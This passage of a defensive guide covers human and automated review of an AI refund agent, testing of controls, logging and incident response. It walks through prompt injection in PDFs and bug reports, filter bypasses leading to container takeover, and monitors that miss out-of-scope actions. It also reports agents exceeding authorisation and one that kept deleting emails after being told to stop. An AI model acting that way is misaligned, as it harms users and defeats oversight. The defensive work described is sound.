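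Suppose a customer writes that the glass door of a £420 oven arrived broken and asks for a full refund. The amount is above the shop's current £200 threshold, so a person has to approve it.

1. The refund service pauses the payment and saves the proposed refund, the ticket, the order record and the version of the policy. If the review system is unavailable, the refund stays pending. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, uses the same default in an example of an approval workflow.
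2. The review system shows the exact effect, the recipient and the source of the request, along with the evidence.
3. A qualified person decides. This person has to know the products well enough to judge the photograph, and must have the authority to refuse.
4. The review system signs an approval that contains a digest of the refund's details, the reviewer's name and an expiry time, for instance 30 minutes later.
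5. Just before paying, the refund service recomputes the digest and compares it with the approved one. It also confirms that the approval is unused and unexpired, and that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime.
6. The refund service marks the approval as used, pays once and records the result. It sends the payment provider a unique identifier, so that a retry after a lost connection doesn't pay twice.

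The digest should cover everything that could change the action's effect. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call in terms of the people and agents behind it, the operation, target, arguments, permitted scope and time, and the evidence of where it came from. For the oven, the digest should cover at least the order, item, amount, currency, card, reason code and ticket.

If the action can change after approval, the shop may pay a refund that nobody reviewed. Even without an attacker, a new message from the customer might lead the agent to recalculate the amount, or "the customer's card" might refer to a different card by the time the payment runs. Any change to the approved details should start a new review. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, which summarises NVIDIA guidance, also advises against reusing an approval for a later action. The shop shouldn't offer a button that approves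 all further refunds to the same customer.

A second failure occurs when the agent writes the summary that the reviewer reads. If a false claim has misled the agent, the summary will repeat it, and the reviewer may take that as confirmation. The review system should instead build the screen from the order record, the original ticket and the saved refund request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using a separate recorder to log the agent's actual tool calls. They warn that an independent summary can also be wrong, so reviewers need links to the underlying records and a clear notice when information is missing.

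### A bad and a good screen for the same refund

| Part of the screen | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | "Run `issue_refund`?" | "Pay £420.00 for one oven. The shop can't recall this payment." |
| Recipient | "Customer" | The customer's name and the last four digits of the original card |
| Evidence | The agent's summary: "Photo confirms damage" | The customer's photograph beside a picture of the oven the shop sold |
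| Source | Not shown | The original ticket, labelled as an unverified claim, and a note that the account's email address changed four days ago |
| History | Not shown | "£180 refunded 12 days ago. This payment would bring the total to £600 in 30 days." |
| Gaps | Not shown | "No delivery photograph available" |
| Choices | A large "Approve" button and a "Don't ask again" box | Approve this refund, refuse it, ask the customer for more, or pass it to a manager |

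With the bad screen, the reviewer can only trust the agent or look up the order. With the good screen, the reviewer might notice that the photograph shows a different oven, or that someone may have taken over the account. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, so the good screen should show the photograph before the agent's conclusion.

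Uninformative prompts have contributed to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also wanted to know whether an action matched their intent, whether they could undo it and whether they could trace it afterwards.

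Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better screen helps. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions with one of four screens, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact parameters added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
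| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Reviewers did not do well with either screen when a violation depended on several earlier steps, approving 7 of 30 such requests on each. Bad requests are much rarer in a real queue, so the shop's reviewers may be less alert than these volunteers.

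### Choosing a form of approval

| Form | Suitable actions | Main weakness | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | Costly actions that one trained person can judge | One tired or dishonest person can let a bad action through | The £420 oven refund |
| Two approvers | Rare actions with severe effects, or with a risk of insider fraud | Slow, and the second person may rely on the first | A £5,000 refund to a business customer |
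| Delay with a right to cancel | Actions that cause no harm until they take effect, if someone is likely to notice a mistake | Silence counts as consent | A new delivery address that takes effect after two hours |
| Review afterwards | Small actions with a limit on the total loss | It can't prevent the first loss | Refunds below £200 |

A second approver helps less than multiplying the miss rates suggests, because some bad refunds can fool both people. If each approver independently catches 70% of bad refunds, together they catch 91%. If 15% of bad refunds look genuine to everyone because the screen lacks the necessary evidence, two people who each still catch 70% overall catch about 82% together. With the costs used to set the threshold, a second approver is worth the cost for refunds above roughly £1,950 in the first case and £3,300 in the second. The second approver should decide without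 seeing the first one's opinion.

A delay works best when the person affected can cancel the change. If the shop later lets its agent change delivery addresses, the shop could notify the customer at both the old and new contact details, since the real customer may recognise fraud that staff would miss. The service that carries out the change must also enforce the cancellation. Yan recounts an incident in which an agent kept deleting a researcher's emails after the researcher told it to stop.

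People who watch an agent and interrupt it rely on a similar right to cancel. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let the agent act automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more. This may be a sensible way to supervise coding, where the user can see the work develop, but it would not suit refunds, which take effect in seconds.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards requires a way to correct mistakes as well as find them. If staff discover that the agent wrongly refused a refund, they can still pay it, but money sent to a fraudster is harder to recover.

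### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a second model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules allow some routine actions, and a model checks the rest. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a second pass reasons about the flagged actions. In the original design, the model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive.

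Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version missed about 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised, and blocked about 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated a vague remark from the user as permission.

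In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. This is good evidence that an automated reviewer can beat a person clicking through dozens of prompts, but much weaker evidence that it can beat a trained person who checks a few refunds carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

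OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped. It also cut stops for human approval about 200-fold. Testers still found ways to mislead it, and OpenAI doesn't treat it as a guarantee of security.

An independent test produced much worse figures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the automated reviewers in Claude Code, Qwen Code and Codex approved 54%, 80% and 93% of actions outside the permitted scope. However, 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying that it should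 delete only the user's own.

When the researchers stated the rules, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer permitted actions. Stronger models did not consistently improve results. With the rules included, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. Writing down what an agent may do therefore seems a better first step than using a stronger reviewer.

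Willison still prefers a sandbox's fixed limits to a probabilistic reviewer, and that is the right choice for anything a fixed rule can decide. But a sandbox can't compare a photograph with an order, and an automated reviewer might spot a mismatch that a busy person would miss. The shop could use an automated reviewer to refer extra refunds to staff for review, but shouldn't let it cancel a required human review.

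### Whether human review can scale

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) expects companies to deploy thousands of agents and reports that experts don't always recommend human review. Checking every action can take too many people. If 1,000 agents each proposed 40 refunds a day and one person could review 60, checking every refund would take 667 reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

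The usual reply is to keep human review for a small number of actions. If 1% of those refunds needed approval, seven reviewers would be enough. In an illustration OpenAI gives from its own use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask a person about the other three.

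This reply is convincing only if fixed limits also contain the harm from unreviewed actions. A limit of £1,000 a day for each of 1,000 agents would allow £1 million a day in unreviewed refunds, so a large deployment also needs a shared limit. Reviewers who see only rare, difficult cases may also lose the skills they need to judge them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their expertise. The shop could have each reviewer handle a few tickets a week from the beginning, without the agent.

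### Measuring the quality of review

Planted test cases are the most direct measure of whether reviewers catch bad actions. Every day, the shop can add one invented bad refund request to each reviewer's queue, such as one with a photograph of the wrong product or one that repeats an earlier claim. Reviewers should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are. The refund service must recognise each test case and refuse to pay it, even if the reviewer approves it. The shop should also plant some valid requests that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

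After six working weeks, each reviewer would have judged 30 bad test cases. If someone caught 21 of them, their measured catch rate would be 70%, but their true rate could plausibly be from 52% to 83%. The shop therefore should not rank its staff on a few weeks of results.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bad refunds caught | Lapses in attention or skill | Easy or repetitive cases raise the score |
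| Good refunds refused | Excessive caution | Many customers never complain |
| Catch rate by position in the queue | Fatigue during a shift | Each part of the shift has few test cases |
| Agreement with a second person who can't see the first decision | Missed errors and unclear rules | Both people may miss the same thing |
| Time spent and evidence opened | Approvals without any real check | A reviewer can open a photograph without comparing it |
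| Long runs of approvals | Decisions worth auditing | Most refunds are good |

Yu and colleagues recommend auditing long runs of approvals. If 0.5% of refunds are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 60 in a row about 74% of the time, so a long run is a reason to recheck some decisions, not evidence of carelessness. They also suggest showing reviewers changes in their approval rate alongside the defects found later. In the shop, those defects would include false claims that staff discover when they inspect returned goods.

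The measured catch rate should replace the assumed 70% in the break-even formula. It can also help the shop decide what to improve. A rate that is low all day may mean that the screen lacks evidence or that reviewers need training. If the rate falls only late in a shift, shorter shifts may be enough.

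## Testing the controls and responding when one fails

Planted refunds measure how well reviewers work. The shop can test its other controls similarly, by attempting something each one should stop. It needs to repeat these tests because an update can disable a control without anyone noticing.

### Testing the effect instead of the refusal

Asking the agent for something forbidden and seeing whether it declines mostly tests the model. If the model refuses to write a script that looks for the payment key, the script never runs and the shop learns nothing about the sandbox.

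A refusal in chat is also a poor guide to what a model does with tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same harmful requests with and without tools. Between 10% and 52% of the requests a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Adding safety reminders to the instructions narrowed this gap in all five models but didn't eliminate it in any of them. The models were fairly small or old, and the requests with tools also named the tools to use, so current models may do better. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found a similar mismatch in other open models and warns that a written refusal doesn't prove that the model withheld the call.

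Gupta and colleagues' scoring method is worth copying. They wrote 20 fixed rules that checked only the name and arguments of each tool call, not the text the model wrote alongside it.

The shop should run most tests without the model. A tester can submit the forbidden script, connection or image directly to the control, then inspect the system that the control protects. OpenAI likewise recommends validating each control at its boundary and keeping evidence of the attempt and the outcome.

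| Control | Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A script tries to write to the read-only disk and to a folder on the host | Both writes fail | The script, the errors, and the files' digests before and after |
| Egress allowlist | A program on the harness's machine tries to contact an unlisted server that the shop owns, by name and by both forms of internet address | Nothing reaches the server | Logs from the proxy, the firewall and the server |
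| Secrets protection | Staff load a fake payment key into a test copy of the refund service and run 50 sample tickets | The key appears nowhere outside that service | Searches of logs, emails and the model's context, including encoded forms of the key |
| Signature check | Staff try to deploy a harmless unsigned image | The admission gate refuses it | The image's digest, the gate's reason, and a list of what is running |
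| SBOM check | Staff attach the previous release's signed SBOM to a new image | The gate refuses the image because the digests differ | Both digests and the gate's reason |
| Approval | A reviewer approves a £20 test refund, and the tester reuses the approval for £25 | The refund service refuses to pay | Both versions of the request, and the payment provider's test records |

Each test needs a counterpart that should succeed, such as a permitted write or a properly signed image. Otherwise, a crashed proxy would pass the egress test.

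Staff should also check that each test can fail. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) recommends tests that fail when someone removes the control. In a test environment, staff could switch off the firewall rule and rerun the egress test. If it still passes, something else is blocking the connection, or the unlisted server was never running.

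### Controls that leave another route open

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues carried out two such tests on proprietary agents in 2025 and reported them in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (IBM Research, May 2026).

One agent diagnosed bugs that people reported on GitHub. The testers could read its code, and they attacked a copy in an isolated environment. Anyone who could report a bug could hide instructions in the report. The agent acted only after a developer tagged the report, but the page the developer saw didn't show the hidden text, which the agent read in full. The agent could run only approved commands, and a filter banned some options. The filter blocked one way of starting another program but missed others with the same effect. The testers took control of the container and could then reach stored copies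 of other repositories.

The other product let customers build their own agents. Its model flagged a piece of code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also ran customers' code without involving the model, so the model's safeguards had no effect there. The container had unrestricted network access, and files from one session persisted into later ones.

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed the design of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had more defences, including sandboxes for many tools, but its main session ran outside a sandbox by default. A hijacked agent could in theory change its own security settings. Three systems are too few to show how common such gaps are, but the two penetration tests show that formal security reviews can miss them.

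The September 2026 study by Dai and colleagues covers many more projects in less depth. They examined the code, settings, documentation and tests of 157 open-source agents with at least 100 stars on GitHub. For each agent, they recorded how it could act, its safeguards, its tests, and how ordinary steps could combine into a harmful action.

In 152 of the 157 projects (96.8%), the agent could do similar things in several ways, so a control on one might not cover another. For example, an agent might be able to change a file through a file tool, a command line or a plugin. Of these projects, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation and 106 had sandboxing or another form of isolation. Ordinary software tests appeared in 137 of the 157 projects, but only 8 (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

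The study didn't check whether the routes were exploitable or whether the safeguards worked, so the 96.8% is not a vulnerability rate. Some developers may also keep their security tests private. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they agreed, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gap between ordinary tests and tests for attacks.

Both studies found controls that covered one route to an asset when they should have protected the asset itself. Kodathala's gateway had the same weakness when agents used built-in tools that bypassed it. Dai and colleagues recommend defining each control by the asset it protects. The shop could list every route to its money and customer data, then repeat the relevant test on each one. A customer's address, for instance, could leave in an email, a log entry or a request to the model provider.

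### One hostile ticket

Suppose an attacker buys a £180 coffee machine, falsely claims that it arrived broken and attaches a PDF containing a malicious font and hidden instructions for the agent. We assume that the model follows every instruction so that we can see what the other controls do.

| Stage | What the attacker wants | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The reader opens the PDF | The font runs the attacker's code through the flaw in `pagefonts` 3.1.0 | The attack fails because the SBOM check kept that version out. An unknown flaw might work, but the code would be in a microVM with no network or secrets |
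| The text reaches the model | The model obeys the hidden instructions | It does, by assumption |
| `read_order` | Another customer's address | The authorisation layer denies the call |
| `run_script` | The payment key, sent to an outside server | The sandbox contains no key and has no network |
| The script's result | A £420 refund | The harness rejects it because the customer paid only £180 |
| `send_email` | The shop's refund rules, sent to an accomplice | The mailing service uses the address on the order, so the attacker receives the rules instead |
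| `issue_refund` | £180 for a working machine | The refund service pays, because the amount is below the £200 review threshold and within the other limits |

The attacker ends up with £180 and a copy of the refund rules, even though every control worked as designed. There is at least a one-in-four chance that staff will check the refund afterwards. If the machine had cost £420, a person would have examined the photograph before the shop paid. The signature check made no difference because the attack came through a ticket, not the software supply chain.

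### Why miss rates may not multiply

Fixed limits stopped most of this attack, but for a false claim the shop relies on checks that sometimes miss. Suppose that for refunds above the threshold, a search for repeated claims misses 5% of bad refunds, an automated reviewer misses 10% and a person misses 30%. Multiplying these rates gives

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0015, or 0.15%

so 15 of every 10,000 bad refunds would get past all three checks. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, this calculation requires the layers to fail independently. In other words, a refund that gets past one check must be no more likely than any other bad refund to get past the next.

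A convincing fake photograph breaks that assumption, just as it can with two human approvers. In the worst case, the other two checks also miss every refund that the best check misses. The combined miss rate is then 5%, about 33 times the calculated figure.

Even a rare shared cause can matter more than all the independent failures together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes this point about two protective barriers. The same reasoning works for three checks. Let *s* be the chance that a shared cause defeats all of them, and let *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ be their independent miss rates when it doesn't. The combined miss rate is

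*s* + (1 − *s*)·*q*₁·*q*₂·*q*₃

If *s* is 1% and the other rates are unchanged, the result is about 1.15%, nearly eight times the result without the shared cause.

The shop's controls could share several causes of failure:

- One administrator's account can change the authorisation policy, the egress allowlist and the admission gate.
- Two automated checks use the same model, or models that make similar mistakes.
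- Several services approve requests by default when a database they all use is down.
- The reviewer sees only the evidence that the automated check has already accepted.

The shop can remove some of these, for example by having different people administer the gate and the proxy. A reviewer who can check delivery records or a returned item has evidence that a fake photograph can't affect.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks miss the same actions, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two model-based judges each missed 10.5% of these. Together they would have missed 1.1% if their failures were independent, but they missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules combined with one judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

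This supports combining different kinds of check, but the study didn't include attackers who adapted to the defences. On actions from an area the rules weren't written for, the rules alone missed 52.9%. Some actions may also be hard for any judge, and Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explained. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the layers protecting agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

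A check's own score can also mislead. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Several of the study's conclusions also depended on whether sending an action to a person counted as stopping it. The shop should count a bad refund as stopped only if the person refuses it.

The shop should therefore send planted bad refunds through all the checks together and count how many get paid in a test account. To be 95% confident that the combined miss rate is below 0.15%, the shop would need to send about 2,000 varied bad refunds and have the checks catch every one.

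### What to log

The log should let someone reconstruct why a refund happened and whether the money moved. OpenAI gives a minimum list of fields, which for one refund could contain:

- the ticket, the customer, the agent's release and the model's identifier
- digests of the ticket and attachments, and the version of the policy
- the proposed amount, card and reason code
- each control's decision, and the reviewer's name if there was one
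- the payment provider's transaction number, or the reason for refusal

One identifier should connect all these records. Staff can keep the original ticket and attachments separately, with tighter access, so the log doesn't become another large store of customer data.

Recording what the agent read is as important as recording what it did. Anthropic warns that after a malicious tool result misleads an agent, the log may show only a successful, authorised call. If the log also includes the attachment's digest, staff can at least find the file and any other ticket that included it.

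The six agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate recommend several independent monitoring systems that check each other. Each night, the shop could compare the payment provider's transactions with the refund service's log. A transaction with no matching log entry could mean that someone has stolen the provider's key.

Existing security software may not detect a hijacked agent. In the 2025 penetration tests, Eykholt and colleagues found that cloud monitoring raised no alarm because the agents' actions came from trusted internal services.

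Strong isolation can hide even more from monitoring tools. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches the programs and files on each computer for signs of an attack. When Claude Cowork ran code in a virtual machine on an employee's computer, this software could detect only that the virtual machine was running. Anthropic at first offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, and acknowledged that the logs were not the same as live monitoring.

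Cowork now provides more information. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a live stream of events, including tool calls, connected folders and approval decisions. An administrator must turn it on, and current versions leave out prompts and tool inputs unless the company chooses to include them. Without those inputs, an investigator might learn that a command ran but not what it was. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta feature that also gives enterprise customers session transcripts.

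Endpoint software still can't inspect the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, where a customer's endpoint software can't monitor them either. Companies therefore depend on records the product itself produces.

The shop's microVMs create a similar problem, because destroying a microVM also destroys the evidence inside it. The harness should save every script, its input and its output before that happens. The proxy, refund service and mailing service should keep their own records outside the sandbox.

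### Responding to an incident

Suppose a member of staff who is checking sampled refunds notices the same photograph on two customers' tickets. Both PDFs contain hidden text claiming that the warehouse has confirmed the damage. The shop could respond in five steps:

1. **Stop the agent.** Staff switch it off, send new tickets to people and hold any emails or refunds that are still waiting.
2. **Revoke its authority.** The token service cancels existing refund tokens and issues no more. Staff then confirm that the refund service rejects a request with an old token. If an intruder may have reached the refund service itself, they also replace the payment provider's key.
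3. **Trace completed effects.** A search of the logs finds nine such tickets from one day. The agent paid five refunds of £180, or £900 in total. The other four are waiting for a reviewer because each would have exceeded the £1,000 daily limit. Staff also read the emails the agent sent on those tickets.
4. **Repair the damage.** The shop tries to recover the £900 and corrects the order records. If personal data has leaked, it checks whether it has to notify anyone.
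5. **Add a test.** Staff add a check that holds a refund if its photograph closely resembles one from an earlier claim. They turn the nine tickets into test cases, then confirm that the tests fail when the new check is off.

The second step is separate because stopping the agent doesn't cancel its tokens. In the third step, staff have to distinguish attempts from actions that took effect, because counting all nine tickets as losses would overstate the damage by £720. They should also search for related cards and delivery addresses, since a slightly edited photograph would have a different digest.

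OpenAI recommends deciding in advance who responds, how they stop the agent and what has to happen before it resumes. In this case, the agent's owner could require every test to pass before the agent restarts and have a person approve all refunds for the first week afterwards. If an update caused the incident, the shop should return to the last approved version, unless that version has a serious known flaw.

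Some steps can be automatic. For example, the refund service could suspend the agent whenever its records don't match the payment provider's. OpenAI advises limiting automated responses to narrow actions that people have approved beforehand, and leaving serious or unclear incidents to human judgement. Under those limits, a false alarm would delay some refunds but wouldn't delete records or cancel orders.

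The shop should run drills before it gives the agent more autonomy. OpenAI suggests including a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Staff can measure how long it takes to stop the agent and how much longer its last access token keeps working. A drill may also show that only one person knows how to replace the payment key, which would be a problem if that person were away.

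### When to run the tests again

The six acceptance tests are quick and should give the same result every time, so the shop can run them every night and before each release. Nightly runs can catch unannounced changes, such as a hosting provider resetting a firewall rule. Tests that involve the model or reviewers take longer, so the shop can run them when something relevant changes.

| Change | Tests to run |
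|---|---|
| Model version or provider | The 100 test tickets and the hostile ticket |
| Agent's instructions or skills | The same |
| New tool, or a new parameter on an existing one | The same, plus the acceptance tests on every route the tool adds |
| Harness, sandbox, proxy or refund service | All six acceptance tests and the hostile ticket |
| New network destination, permission or credential | Egress and secrets tests, and the hostile ticket |
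| Signing workflow, supplier or SBOM generator | Signature and SBOM tests, including images that should pass |
| Review threshold, screen or staff | Approval test and planted refunds |

OpenAI also treats greater autonomy as a reason for a new security review. If the shop raised the review threshold from £200 to £300, no software would change, but the hostile ticket could trigger a larger refund without review. The shop should run the test with the higher amount before approving the new threshold.
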